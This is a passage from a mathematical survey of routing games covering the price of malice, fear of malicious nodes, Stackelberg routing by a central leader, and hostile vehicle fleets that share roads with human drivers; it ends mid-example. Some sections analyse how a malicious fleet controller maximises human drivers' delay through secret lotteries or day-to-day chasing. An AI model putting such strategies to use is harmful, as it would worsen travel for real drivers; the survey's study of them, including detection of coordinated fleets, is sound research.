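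For linear latencies without tolls, the reason is already in the proof of the 5/2 bound. If each player switched, on its own, to its optimal route, their delays would add up to at most C/3 + (5/3)OPT, where C is the total delay at equilibrium. Let the stability margin S be the total extra delay from these switches, divided by C. The sum is then (1 + S)C, which gives

C/OPT ≤ 5/(2 + 3S)

The ratio can reach 5/2 only if S is 0. Since no player gains by switching, S is 0 only if every player is indifferent. Hill and colleagues credit the general form of this bound to Seaton and Brown, and use a linear program to tighten it for some classes of polynomial latencies.

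Hill and colleagues conclude that games with the worst possible equilibria need fine-tuning and are unlikely to occur. But their theorem covers only games that reach the worst ratio exactly, and equilibria that are almost as bad can be more robust. In the three-player game, suppose each player's g-link, the first of its two links, has latency αx instead of x. For α above 1, each player strictly prefers the detour when the others take it, and the detour equilibrium meets the bound 5/(2 + 3S) exactly. This equilibrium disappears only when p exceeds (α − 1)/(α + 2).

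| Latency of g-links | Delay on detours without malice | Ratio to optimum | Stability margin | p at which detours disappear | Delay just above that p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.1x | 5.1 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.24 |
| 2x | 6 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 4x | 8 | 1.60 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 10 |

With latency 2x, the bad equilibrium still has twice the optimal delay, and a player who left it would face a sixth more delay. Malice below the threshold raises the delay, from 6 to 7.2 at p = 0.2. With latency 4x, enough malice to stop players from taking the detours adds more delay than it removes. Piliouras and colleagues argue that after a slight change to such a game, players would reach the bad equilibrium only from a negligible set of starting points. That is plausible for 1.1x, where players prefer the detour only if they expect fewer than about 5% of the others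 to go direct, but for 2x that share rises to one third.

This affects any price of malice that compares worst equilibria. In the original three-player game, the ratio of the worst equilibrium with malice to the worst one without it is 1 at p = 0 and drops to 0.4 as soon as p is positive. A rate like the one Babaioff and colleagues use would be minus infinity. Such figures mostly reflect which equilibrium the analyst assumed at the start. Reporting the best equilibrium as well, or leaving out equilibria that cannot survive a small mistake, would be more informative.

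Harm can also depend on a tie between routes. In Gairing's large ring with one expected malicious player, selfish players have a delay of 10 instead of 3, and they are indifferent between their detours and their direct routes. Slightly more malice would end the detours and lower the delay to about 6. The rise from 3 to 6 does not depend on a tie, so the finding that harm grows in proportion to the number of malicious players still holds. The upper bounds also hold, because they apply to every equilibrium.

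Delays can also be worse than in the worst equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues also studied nonatomic games in which drivers learn in discrete steps and react strongly to the delays they meet. Suppose two identical links have latency xᵏ and all drivers switch each day to the link that was empty the day before. Every trip takes 1, while an even split would take 1/2ᵏ. The average delay is 2ᵏ times the optimum, although the price of anarchy for such latencies grows only about as fast as k/ln k.

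### Fear of a hidden enemy

In the virus game, the threat of malice can help even if no attack takes place. Selfish nodes buy too little protection, but if they know that some nodes only pretend to have the software, and they prepare for the worst, they buy more of it. Moscibroda and colleagues measured the gain by the fear factor, which is the inverse of their price of malice for b malicious nodes:

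Ψ(b) = 1/PoM(b)

A fear factor above 1 is a windfall. Dabrowski gives the bounds behind its upper limit, where s is the number of selfish nodes and L the loss from an infection. Without malice, the worst equilibrium costs at most (6/√π)(s/L)^(1/3) times the optimum. With malicious nodes whose number the others know, it can cost at least (1/8)(s/L)^(1/3) times the optimum. Dividing the first by the second gives

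Ψ(b) ≤ 48/√π ≈ 27

for any number of nodes. This is a ceiling, and no example comes with it in which fear makes the system 27 times better. Much of the 27 may come from loose constants. The best known lower bound on the price of anarchy in this game is (1/4)(s/L)^(1/3), and if that were the true value, the ceiling would be 2.

A grid of 100 by 100 nodes with L = 100 shows how fear of a malicious node can reduce the total cost. In the equilibrium without malice, every second column is protected, and the total cost is 10,000. Suppose all nodes know that there is one malicious node but not where it is. An unprotected node in a column of 100 must allow for a malicious neighbour that joins its column to the next one, which would double its expected loss to about 2. In one equilibrium, two nodes in each unprotected column also install the software, which splits the column into two groups of 49.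 One corner node of the grid can then go without it. A malicious node can join two such groups into one of 99, for an expected loss of 0.99 each, so no other node needs to install the software. The total cost is about 7,550, including the most damage the malicious node can do.

Other equilibria may cost more, but never more than 1 per selfish node, which is also the limit without malice. So on this grid, nodes that prepare for the worst cannot be worse off than in the equilibrium without malice. But if they knew there were 100 malicious nodes, each would have to allow for all 100 being connected to it. Everyone would then install the software, which would bring the cost back to 1 per selfish node and eliminate the gain.

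Fear can therefore produce a windfall only if it prompts a precaution that also protects others and that selfish players take too rarely. According to Moscibroda and colleagues, the players must also be highly risk averse. They must know about the threat as well, because according to Schmid, malice never lowers the cost when they do not. Fear plays no part in the routing game of Babaioff and colleagues, where drivers respond to the delays they actually meet.

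Schmid suggested that designers might use the threat of malicious players to increase cooperation, for instance in peer-to-peer networks, and Dabrowski also saw it as a possible tool. But a designer could encourage the same precautions by subsidising them, without letting in malicious nodes or keeping players worried about a threat that doesn't exist.

Actual punishment can have a similar effect. Babaioff and colleagues sketch a prisoner's dilemma for three players who can cooperate, defect or inspect. Inspecting lowers the payoff of the inspector and of anyone who defects. No selfish player would inspect, but a malicious one might, and with suitable payoffs the other two would then cooperate. Their relative gain can be arbitrarily large.

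### When the malicious player anticipates the response

The routing examples depend on malicious players who ignore how the others will react. In a nonatomic game, malicious traffic leaves the selfish delay unchanged if it nowhere exceeds the ordinary equilibrium loads. A malicious player with a share α of the traffic can ensure this on every network, for every α below 1, by spreading its traffic over the routes in the same proportions as in the equilibrium without malice. A malicious player that foresaw the reduction in delay could therefore always prevent it. In the network with the −d/9, it would send half its traffic through p and half through q, and none over the link between them.

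The same is true in Gairing's three-player game. If malicious players took the detour instead of the grand tour, the detours would remain an equilibrium and the delay would stay at 5. On the virus grid, the malicious node would do more harm if the other nodes did not know about it, because it could then join two whole columns and raise the total cost to 10,201.

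## What a central authority can achieve by routing part of the traffic

A player that controls part of the traffic and can predict how selfish drivers will respond can also help them. In Stackelberg routing, the traffic again totals one unit, and a leader routes a share α of it first. The selfish drivers, or followers, then settle into an equilibrium around the leader's routes. If the leader puts a load gₑ on each link and the followers add fₑ, the total load is tₑ = fₑ + gₑ. Unlike most measures of malice, the social cost C here includes the delay of the controlled traffic. Researchers compare C with OPT, the lowest cost a planner could reach by routing everyone.

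The leader might be an internet provider that routes part of the traffic crossing its network, or a navigation app whose users follow its advice. Self-driving cars are a less clear example, because their software often picks the fastest route for its own passengers (Brown and Das, 2026, *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*).

A leader that puts no more traffic on any link than the link carries at the ordinary equilibrium does not change the outcome. It can therefore always avoid doing harm, but it can improve the outcome only by exceeding the equilibrium load on at least one link.

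### Scale and Largest Latency First

The two standard strategies both start from the optimal flow, which a leader can compute efficiently if xℓₑ(x) is convex on every link.

- *Scale* multiplies the optimal flow by α and sends the leader's traffic along the result.
- *Largest Latency First* ranks the routes of the optimal flow by their delay in that flow. The leader fills the slowest route up to its optimal amount, then the next slowest, and so on until it has no traffic left.

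In Pigou's network, the optimal flow puts half the traffic on the constant link and half on the variable one. The total latency is 0.75 in this flow and 1 without a leader. Under Scale, a leader that controls a fifth of the traffic sends 0.1 over each link. All the followers take the variable link, which then carries 0.9, so the total latency is 0.9² + 0.1 = 0.91. Under Largest Latency First, the leader sends its whole 0.2 over the constant link, because that link has the higher latency in the optimal flow (1, against 1/2 on the variable link). The total latency is then 0.8² + 0.2 = 0.84.

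Scale does worse here because it sends half the leader's traffic over a link that the followers would fill anyway. Largest Latency First reaches the optimum once the leader controls half the traffic, whereas Scale reaches it only when the leader controls all the traffic. However, the leader's own drivers bear the longer delays under Largest Latency First. With a leader's share of 0.2, their delay is 1, while the followers' delay is 0.8.

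### Guarantees on parallel links

Roughgarden proved that on parallel links Largest Latency First keeps total latency within 1/α times the optimum for any latency functions, and within 4/(3 + α) times the optimum for linear ones. Without a leader, the price of anarchy has no upper limit when latency functions can be arbitrarily steep, even on two links. A leader who controls a tenth of the traffic can keep total latency to at most 10 times the optimum.

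Swamy gives a short proof in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*. Let L be the followers' delay, and let Λ be the optimal-flow latency of the last link the leader fills. In the optimal flow, the leader's other links have latency at least Λ, and the links it doesn't use have latency at most Λ.

L cannot exceed Λ. If it did, every link the leader had not completely filled would have a higher latency, and therefore a higher load, than in the optimal flow. The filled links carry at least their optimal loads, so the total load would be more than one unit.

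It follows that no link with leader traffic is slower than in the optimal flow. If followers share the link, its latency is L, which is at most Λ. If they do not, its load is at most the optimal load. The leader's traffic therefore costs at most OPT. The optimal flow sends at least α units over links with latency Λ or more, so OPT ≥ αΛ ≥ αL. Adding the followers' cost gives

C ≤ OPT + (1 − α)L ≤ OPT + ((1 − α)/α) · OPT = OPT/α

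The linear bound follows from the same fact about the leader's links. The followers could have used the part of the optimal flow that the leader left open, and at the current latencies that would not have saved them time. Hence C ≤ Σₑ oₑℓₑ(tₑ), where oₑ is the optimal load, and

C − OPT ≤ Σₑ oₑ(ℓₑ(tₑ) − ℓₑ(oₑ))

The terms in this sum for links with leader traffic are zero or negative. The term for each other link is at most a quarter of the link's total delay, by the argument behind the 4/3 bound. Those other links carry at most 1 − α units of traffic, all with delay L, so the sum is at most (1 − α)L/4. Every link has a delay of at least L, so the average delay C is also at least L. Therefore C − OPT ≤ (1 − α)C/4, which rearranges to C ≤ 4/(3 + α) · OPT.

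For a class of latencies with price of anarchy ρ, one can replace the quarter by 1 − 1/ρ, and the bound becomes

C/OPT ≤ ρ/(1 + α(ρ − 1))

This bound equals 4/(3 + α) for ρ = 4/3 and approaches 1/α as ρ grows. It is somewhat stronger than the bound α + (1 − α)ρ that Swamy states for such classes. For polynomials of degree 4 and a leader who controls half the traffic, this bound is 1.37 and Swamy's is 1.58.

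### When a share is too small to help

No strategy can guarantee a ratio below 4/(3 + α). For α = 0.2, an example is a network with one link of constant latency 1 and another of latency 1.25x. Without a leader, selfish drivers fill the variable link until its latency is 1, which happens at a load of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 take the constant link, and the total latency is 1. If a leader with a share of 0.2 sends all its traffic over the constant link, it only replaces the drivers who were already there. The followers still put 0.8 on the other link, so the total latency stays at 1. The optimum puts 0.4 on the variable link and has a total latency of 0.8, so the ratio is 1.25, exactly 4/3.2. If the variable link's latency instead stays near 0 and rises steeply to 1 just before its load reaches 1 − α, the same argument gives a ratio close to 1/α.

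In *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, Sharma and Williamson (2009) defined the Stackelberg threshold as the smallest amount of traffic a leader must control to make any difference. For parallel links with linear latencies, they proved that this threshold equals the smallest equilibrium load among the links that carry more traffic in the optimum than at equilibrium.

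The leader wants to raise the load on one of the links that selfish drivers underuse. At first, each unit of traffic it sends there displaces one unit of followers to other links, so the load does not change. The load starts to rise only once all the followers have left, when the leader's traffic on the link equals the link's equilibrium load. The leader therefore needs the least traffic to take over the link with the smallest equilibrium load.

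In Pigou's network, the constant link is empty at equilibrium, so the threshold share a leader must exceed to improve on equilibrium is 0, and even a leader with very little traffic helps. If the variable link's latency is 1.25x, the threshold is 0.2. A leader with a share of 0.4 then lowers the average latency from 1 to 0.85, and one with 0.6 reaches the optimum of 0.8. Three quarters of the possible reduction therefore comes from the second fifth of the traffic, after no reduction from the first. An authority that starts with a small fleet and sees no effect can't conclude that a larger one would fail too.

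### Finding the best strategy

Largest Latency First has the best possible worst-case guarantee on parallel links, but another strategy may do better on a particular network. Roughgarden proved that finding the best strategy for a given network is NP-hard, even for parallel links with linear latencies.

Kumar and Marathe showed why the best strategy is hard to find and how to avoid most of the difficulty. Under the best strategy, all links with followers have the same latency, and all links with only leader traffic have the same marginal cost. If we knew these two numbers, each link would have only two possible loads, one for each group. We would then have to decide which links belong to which group, subject to the total amount of traffic. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different sizes and values to fit a limited space.

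Their algorithm tries a range of values for the unknown numbers, each larger than the last by a small constant factor, and approximately solves the knapsack problem for each. For polynomial latencies with nonnegative coefficients, it finds a strategy within a factor of 1 + ε of the best one, in time polynomial in the number of links and 1/ε.

In another version of the game, the leader can also reroute its traffic after the followers have settled. This cannot raise the cost, since the leader can leave its traffic where it is. Further rounds bring no additional gain. The followers may no longer be in equilibrium after the rerouting, so any improvement lasts only if they do not respond again.

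### Networks that defeat every leader

Nobody knew whether a bound like 1/α holds on all networks until Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) proved, in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, that no bound depending only on α does. For any α below 1, they built a family of networks on which, under every strategy, the ratio of total travel time to the optimum grows in proportion to the size of the network.

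The idea is easiest to see in a network with several origins and destinations, such as a motorway with k stretches. Long-distance traffic of size (1 − α)/2 has to cross all of them. Each stretch also has a group of local drivers, of size (1 + α)/(2k), who can use either that stretch or a side road of constant latency 1. A stretch has latency 0 when it carries only the long-distance traffic. Its latency rises linearly as local drivers join, reaching 1 when the whole local group uses it.

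A planner would put all local drivers on the side roads. The long-distance traffic would then have no delay, and the total cost would be (1 + α)/2. Selfish local drivers prefer the motorway, which is never slower than the side road. The leader can hold some of them back, but it has only α units of traffic to spread over k stretches. If it puts gᵢ on the side road at stretch i, that stretch has latency 1 − gᵢ · 2k/(1 + α). Adding up over all the stretches, the long-distance trip takes at least

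k − 2kα/(1 + α) = k(1 − α)/(1 + α)

Multiplying by the amount of long-distance traffic and dividing by the planner's cost shows that the ratio to the optimum is at least

k · ((1 − α)/(1 + α))²

With 90 stretches and a leader controlling half the traffic, the long-distance trip takes 30 however the leader divides its traffic, and the total cost is more than ten times the optimum. Without a leader, the trip would take 90. So a leader can still improve greatly on the equilibrium, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee relative to the optimum.

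Bonifaci and colleagues extended the result to a single origin and destination by connecting all the origins to a common starting point and all the destinations to a common end. The latencies of the connecting links rise steeply once traffic exceeds the intended loads. Traffic therefore either divides almost as intended or overloads a connecting link so much that the total latency is high anyway.

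The result covers every way of routing the controlled share, so it also applies when nobody coordinates that share. For example, altruists can do no better than a leader who picks the same routes for them.

### Guarantees that survive

The motorway needs many stretches to do great damage, and Bonifaci and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable. On a network with one origin and one destination, n points and m links, Largest Latency First costs at most

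(n − 1)(m + 1/α) · OPT

Their proof compares the followers' slowest trip at equilibrium with the slowest trip under the routing that makes it as short as possible. Roughgarden had shown that the first is at most n − 1 times the second. Their own bound is too loose to predict the delay on any real network. It is 21 for Braess's network with the shortcut and a leader with half the traffic. But it shows that no fixed network can produce an unlimited ratio, however steep its latencies. With several origins and destinations, their bound grows exponentially with the size of the network.

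The shape of the network matters as well as its size. Swamy proved that on series-parallel networks, Largest Latency First gives a total delay of at most (1 + 1/α) · OPT for any latencies. As on parallel links, each follower's delay is at most Λ, which is now the delay in the optimal flow of the last route the leader fills. The additional 1 arises because a leader's route can have several links, only some of them shared with followers. The shared links add at most Λ to the route's delay, and the others are no slower than in the optimal flow. The total delay of the leader's traffic is therefore at most αΛ + OPT instead of OPT.

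A different kind of guarantee holds on every network and for all latencies. Roughgarden and Tardos had shown that selfish routing never costs more than the best routing of twice as much traffic. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that with a leader, a smaller increase than doubling is enough. Let q be the factor by which the traffic grows in the comparison, and let oₑ now be the loads in the best routing of the larger traffic. The leader follows this routing, scaled down to its own share, so gₑ = (α/q)oₑ. The followers would not save time by spreading themselves in the same proportions, and therefore

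q · C ≤ Σₑ oₑℓₑ(tₑ)

On a link where tₑ is at least oₑ, the term on the right is at most tₑℓₑ(tₑ). On any other link, oₑ is at most tₑ + (oₑ − gₑ), and the latency is no higher than in the larger routing. In both cases

oₑℓₑ(tₑ) ≤ tₑℓₑ(tₑ) + (1 − α/q) · oₑℓₑ(oₑ)

Summing over the links gives (q − 1)C ≤ (1 − α/q) · OPT(q), where OPT(q) is the lowest cost of routing q units. The two factors are equal when

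q = 1 + √(1 − α)

so for this q the leader's cost is at most OPT(q). The factor is 2 without a leader, about 1.71 when the leader has half the traffic and 1.5 when it has three quarters. This does not contradict the motorway example, because a moderate increase in traffic there would also force the planner to use the steep part of the latencies.

A common model of data networks gives a link of capacity u the latency 1/(u − x). In that model, the result means that multiplying every capacity by 1 + √(1 − α) and using Scale brings total latency below that of perfect central routing on the old links. A provider that controls half the traffic would need 71 per cent more capacity, compared with 100 per cent if it controlled none.

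A leader can also combine routing with tolls. Tolls alone can produce the optimal flow on any network, but some drivers may have to pay tolls that are very large relative to the optimal delay. Swamy observed that with Largest Latency First, no follower needs to pay more than OPT/α, measured in units of time. The combination works even on networks where a leader without tolls must fail.

### Linear and polynomial latencies

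The failures above require latencies that rise very steeply. For linear latencies, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 even without a leader, and the question is how quickly it falls as the leader's share of the traffic grows.

If a leader nowhere exceeds the optimal loads, the cost stays within the price of anarchy for the class of latencies. Swamy proved this, as did Correa and Stier-Moses independently in *Stackelberg Routing in Atomic Network Games*. The result limits the harm that a leader might do by following the optimal flow, a danger similar to the one Braess's planner created by adding a shortcut.

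For Scale, Bonifaci and colleagues improved on this with a bound for linear latencies that holds on every network:

C/OPT ≤ 1 + (1 − α)/(1 + 2√(1 − α))

The bound on the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 when the authority controls none of the traffic (α = 0) to 1 when it controls all of it (α = 1). Bonifaci and colleagues found networks that reach this bound whenever 1/√(1 − α) is a whole number. For instance, the bound is 1.125 at α = 3/4. They also extended the bound to concave latencies. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos had already derived the same formula for linear latencies, with a longer proof.

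Other strategies cannot do much better in the worst case. In Braess's network, all followers take the shortcut whatever the leader does. The leader does best by splitting its traffic evenly over the outer routes. Each variable link then carries 1 − α/2, and the cost is 2(1 − α/2)² + α, which is (4 − 2α + α²)/3 times the optimum. The leader must therefore control all the traffic to reach the optimum, whereas half was enough in Pigou's network.

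Scale's bound is never more than 12 per cent above this figure. This compares worst cases, so the gap could be wider on a particular network.

A leader can gain more when the polynomials are steeper, but the result also stays further from the optimum. The table gives upper bounds on C/OPT for a leader with half the traffic.

| Latencies | No leader | Largest Latency First, parallel links | Scale, any network (Swamy) | Scale, any network (Bonifaci and colleagues) |
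|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Polynomials of degree 4 | 2.15 | 1.37 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Any | no limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

### Leaders among a finite number of players

With finitely many players, a leader cannot send a fraction of a player along a route. In *Stackelberg Strategies for Atomic Congestion Games*, Fotakis therefore used a randomized version of Scale, which picks a share α of the players at random and sends each along its route in the optimal solution. Largest Latency First instead picks the players whose optimal routes are slowest. The remaining players then reach the worst equilibrium possible given the leader's choices.

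For players of equal size and linear latencies, the price of anarchy without a leader is 5/2. Fotakis proved that when the leader controls half the players, Scale lowers this ratio to at most 1.75 on average, and Largest Latency First to at most 1.81. Stein and Tamir's *Stackelberg Strategies for Weighted Load Balancing Games* reports that later work showed the 1.81 bound is exact. Scale, which chooses players at random, therefore has the better guarantee here, although Pigou's links suggest the opposite.

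Fotakis's worst-case examples show why Largest Latency First can perform poorly. He combined a game that reaches the ratio of 5/2 with a set of slow private links, one for each controlled player. In the optimum, the private links are the slowest routes, so the leader fills them first and has nobody left to send into the other part of the game. The selfish players would not have used those links anyway, so they can still reach their worst equilibrium. A random choice would have put some controlled players in the same part of the game as the selfish ones.

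He also proposed a third strategy, Cover, for games with many more players than links. It makes sure that each link has at least λ controlled players, or as many as the link has in the optimum if that is fewer. For linear latencies, the ratio is then at most

(4λ − 1)/(3λ − 1)

which is 3/2 for λ = 1 and approaches 4/3 as λ grows. Controlled players who are already on a link make a switching player's own weight, which raises the bound from 4/3 to 5/2, less important.

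The Cover strategy needs at most one controlled player per link to achieve a ratio of 3/2. In a game with 100 links and a million players, 100 controlled players are enough, which is a share α of one in ten thousand. Without them the ratio can be 5/2, no matter how many players there are. A guarantee that depends only on α doesn't show that such a small share can be enough.

On parallel links, the 1/α bound for Largest Latency First holds for finitely many players too, with almost the same proof. The motorway construction also works in this setting, so no leader has a general guarantee on larger networks.

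In Correa and Stier-Moses's model, players with a lot of traffic act as leaders, moving first because they can predict how the small players will respond. A leader's best strategy is hard to characterise, so Correa and Stier-Moses proved bounds on the inefficiency when the leader uses a simpler rule.

When players differ in size, controlling more of them can even make the outcome worse. Stein and Tamir studied jobs of different lengths on identical machines and measured the cost by the load of the busiest machine. With two machines, three jobs of length 4 and two of length 1, every selfish equilibrium has a busiest load of 8, which is optimal. If the leader must control one job of each length and puts both on the same machine, a selfish long job may join them, for a load of 9, while the other two jobs share the second machine, for a load of 5. The selfish long job would gain nothing by moving,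 since the load on its new machine would also be 9. The controlled short job would gain by moving, but the leader has fixed its place. Splitting the two controlled jobs between the machines can also lead to a load of 9.

The harm disappears if the leader may give up control of some jobs. But Stein and Tamir also found a threshold like the one Sharma and Williamson studied. With m machines, a leader who controls less than 1/(m + 1) of the total work cannot improve the worst-case ratio.

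### Small detours for everyone

An authority could ask all drivers to accept a slightly slower route, instead of making some accept a much slower one as a leader does. Cheng and Jiang studied flows in which each driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest route available, and compared the cost of these flows with that of an ordinary equilibrium.

In the chain of ten Pigou networks, where tolerance lowers everyone's delay from 10 to 9.1, a leader can produce the same loads by sending a tenth of the traffic over the constant link at every stage. Its drivers then have a delay of 10 and the others have a delay of 9, so the average is again 9.1. With tolerance, every driver takes a detour of 1 per cent, which is much easier to ask for than the 11 per cent detour that the leader's drivers take.

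How much time such tolerance can save depends on two quantities. Let x be the equilibrium flow and y the new flow. Let T be the time drivers would save if they kept to x but had the latencies of y. They cannot all keep to x, because those latencies occur only if some drivers take other routes. Let R be the additional time these other routes take. The actual saving is T − R.

Since nobody's route is more than a factor 1 + ε slower than the fastest, R is at most ε(C(x) − T). For linear latencies, Cheng and Jiang also show that R is at least T²/C(x), because latencies fall only if many drivers leave the busy links. If t is T as a fraction of C(x), these two facts together give

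t² ≤ ε(1 − t)

and the saving, as a fraction of the equilibrium cost, is at most t − t². For small ε, t is about √ε, which is much larger than ε itself. In the chain of ten networks, ε is 1/90, so t is at most 1/10 and the saving at most 9 per cent. The chain achieves exactly that, so no network with linear latencies could make better use of the same tolerance.

For polynomial latencies of degree d, the largest saving is about √(dε) when the tolerance ε is small, regardless of the size of the network. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the saving is at most 8.6 per cent for linear latencies and about 17 per cent for degree 4.

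Tolerance can also raise the cost by about √(dε) if drivers settle on the wrong routes. Networks of the Braess type can produce both savings and losses of order √ε, even when no route has more than three links. On series-parallel networks, the cost can rise by at most a fraction ε but fall by about hε, where h is the number of links on the longest route. Steering tolerant drivers with a navigation app therefore carries little risk on such a network, but elsewhere the app needs accurate enough latency data to choose the right detours.

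## A hostile controller that moves first, second or at the same time

Stackelberg routing differs from the price of malice in two ways. The controller wants to lower delay instead of raising it, and it chooses its routes before the selfish drivers instead of at the same time. These differences are independent, so a hostile controller can move first and a benevolent one can choose after seeing what the drivers do.

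### Three timings

Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, compare three timings for a fleet that shares the roads with human drivers:

- *Commitment.* The controller fixes its routes, or the odds of a lottery over routes, and the drivers settle into an equilibrium around them.
- *Simultaneous play.* Neither side can commit. In equilibrium, each side's routes are a best response to the other's.
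- *Daily response.* The controller predicts which routes the drivers will take that day, for instance from yesterday's traffic, and picks the best routes against them. The drivers change their habits gradually as they experience delays.

A controller with any aim can move first, second or at the same time. In *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (2007), for example, the leader commits first but cares only about its own traffic, which raises the social cost above that of simultaneous play. In *Social impact of CAVs* (connected and autonomous vehicles), Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) simulated a controller that responds daily, under several aims.

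| The controller wants | Commitment | Simultaneous play | Daily response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low delay for everyone | Stackelberg routing (Bonifaci and colleagues) | Equilibrium models in transport research | Social fleet (Jamróz and colleagues) |
| Low delay for its own traffic | *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* | Equilibrium models in transport research | Selfish fleet (Jamróz and colleagues) |
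| High delay for the others | Secret lottery (Jamróz and Kucharski) | Price of malice (Babaioff and colleagues) | Malicious fleet (Jamróz and colleagues) |

A hostile player can also move last in a game that takes place only once. *Stackelberg Equilibria for Two-Player Network Routing Games on Parallel Networks* (Grimsman, Hespanha and Marden, 2020) studies a router that must reveal its policy before an attacker floods the links. The attacker wants to block legitimate traffic, so the damage is lost traffic instead of delay. In *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (Harks, Henle and colleagues, 2022), each user picks a resource, and an adversary then attacks the busiest ones, raising their users' costs. These games may have no pure equilibrium, but they always have an outcome in which no user could reduce its cost by a factor of more than about 1.2 by switching resources.

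### A hostile leader on two links

The game with two x² links, one unit of selfish traffic and one of malicious traffic also shows the effect of commitment. A leader that visibly puts b on the first link and 1 − b on the second does no harm. The drivers' delay stays at 1 for every b, because fixed loads cannot raise it on parallel links.

Now suppose the leader draws b at random, and the drivers know the odds but not the result. Let b̄ be the average of b and V its variance. If the drivers put an amount a on the first link, the expected latencies are

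first link: (a + b̄)² + V

second link: (2 − a − b̄)² + V

The drivers make these equal by choosing a = 1 − b̄, and their expected delay is then

1 + V

Since b lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, and it reaches this maximum only when the controller flips a fair coin to send the whole malicious unit over one link or the other. The most harmful commitment therefore raises the delay to 1.25, the same as in the equilibrium of simultaneous play.

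The leader gains nothing by moving first here, because the harm comes from the drivers not knowing how the coin fell. If they learned the result before setting out, they would all take the other link and their delay would be 1 again.

Secrecy matters because the latency is convex. With linear latencies, the expected delay depends only on the average load, so a randomly chosen flow has the same effect as a fixed flow with the same average. A hostile leader then can't do any harm on parallel links, even if it keeps its choice of flow secret.

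Jamróz and Kucharski proved a more general result for two separate routes with strictly convex latencies. A malicious leader need only consider lotteries that send the whole fleet over one route or the other. Any other lottery can be made more harmful by replacing each division of the fleet with an all-or-nothing draw, with the odds adjusted so that the two routes are still equally fast if the drivers stay where they are. A load that jumps between extremes has a higher expected latency than one that stays in between, so at least one route becomes slower. Since both routes still take the same time, both are slower. If the routes are identical, the leader's best lottery gives each route some chance of being chosen, because a fleet that always took the same route would do less harm.

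They also state that the game with identical routes has no equilibrium in simultaneous play, but their argument rules out only equilibria in which the fleet doesn't randomise. The x² game of Babaioff and colleagues has an equilibrium in which the fleet chooses by coin toss.

On any network, a hostile leader that can commit to a lottery does at least as much harm as it would in simultaneous play. It can announce the odds it would have used in the simultaneous equilibrium, and the drivers then face the same delay, because all their equilibria against a given lottery have the same delay. Sometimes the leader can do more harm, because copying the routes of the original traffic prevents a windfall of malice.

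If a planner routed all the drivers to minimise their total delay, the game against the hostile controller would be zero-sum. Jamróz and Kucharski point out that, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the outcome would then be the same whoever moved first. The theorem requires that both sides be allowed to randomise.

### Chasing the drivers from day to day

A fleet that responds every day can do more harm than any lottery. Suppose a share a of the drivers, at least half, takes the first of the two links, and the fleet sees this and sends its whole unit there. The drivers' average delay is then

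a(1 + a)² + (1 − a)³ = 1 − 2a + 5a²

This is 1.25 if the drivers split evenly and higher if they don't.

Drivers on the crowded link will start to leave it. Suppose a tenth of all drivers move each day to the link that was faster the day before. If 55 per cent begin on the first link, 45 per cent are there the next day, then 55 per cent again. The fleet joins the majority each day, and the average delay is 1.41. A fleet that knows only yesterday's split sometimes chooses the wrong link, but the drivers' share on the first link then swings between 35 and 65 per cent, and their average delay rises slightly to 1.45. If far fewer drivers moved each day, the split would stay close to even and the delay close to 1.25.

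Jamróz and Kucharski describe the same chase and reach the same conclusion, that over many days it would serve a malicious fleet better than the best commitment. Daily response is also easier to carry out:

- *Prediction.* The fleet needs only a forecast of today's traffic. To commit well, it would have to know which equilibrium the drivers would reach for every routing it might choose.
- *Computation.* Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general. The best response to a known traffic pattern is easy to find if the fleet's objective is convex.
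- *Randomness.* A fleet that moves last never needs a lottery.
- *Waiting time.* A commitment pays off only once the drivers have settled, and nobody knows how long that takes. A daily response also exploits the days before.

Daily response often settles down in simple settings, and the outcome then resembles an equilibrium of simultaneous play. Jamróz and Kucharski leave open when commitment would be better on average. They suspect that a hostile operator would avoid the lottery because wildly varying travel times would reveal it. On the two links above, though, daily response makes a link's latency alternate between about 0.2 and 2.4, a swing at least as large as the coin toss's jump between 0.25 and 2.25. The swings from daily response are more regular, so drivers might learn to anticipate them.

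### One objective with two weights

Jamróz and Kucharski describe all these fleets with a single formula. Let T_H be the total travel time of the human drivers and T_F that of the fleet. The fleet chooses its routes to minimise

F = λ_H T_H + λ_F T_F

The weights determine what kind of fleet it is:

- selfish: λ_H = 0, λ_F = 1
- altruistic: λ_H = 1, λ_F = 0
- social: λ_H = 1, λ_F = 1
- malicious: λ_H = −1, λ_F = 0
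- disruptive: λ_H = −1, λ_F = 1

Unlike a crowd of selfish drivers, a selfish fleet takes into account the delay its vehicles cause one another, so it would route optimally if it made up all the traffic. An altruistic fleet in this sense ignores its own delay completely and may add hours to its own travel time to save the human drivers a few minutes, which a social fleet would not do.

With convex latencies, the fleet's objective F is convex for selfish, altruistic and social fleets, so an operator can find the best routing with standard methods. For a malicious fleet, F is concave, and when the routes are separate, the best response is to send every vehicle down a single route.

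Jamróz and Kucharski's main theorem gives conditions under which a city can detect such a fleet. If λ_F is greater than λ_H, a city that knows the total traffic on every route, the fleet's size and its objective can work out how many fleet vehicles are on each route. The theorem also requires strictly increasing latencies and sufficiently distinct routes. It covers selfish, malicious and disruptive fleets, but not a social fleet, which tops up the human traffic to the optimal flow, so that many different human flows lead to the same total. The theorem has limited practical use against a secret lottery, because the city can count the vehicles only once they are on the road.

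### A fleet and human drivers at a river crossing

Jamróz and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who cross a river every day by one of two routes. They later extended the work in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (2025). If q vehicles take a route, the travel time in minutes is

route A: 5 · (1 + (q/500)²)

route B: 15 · (1 + (q/800)²)

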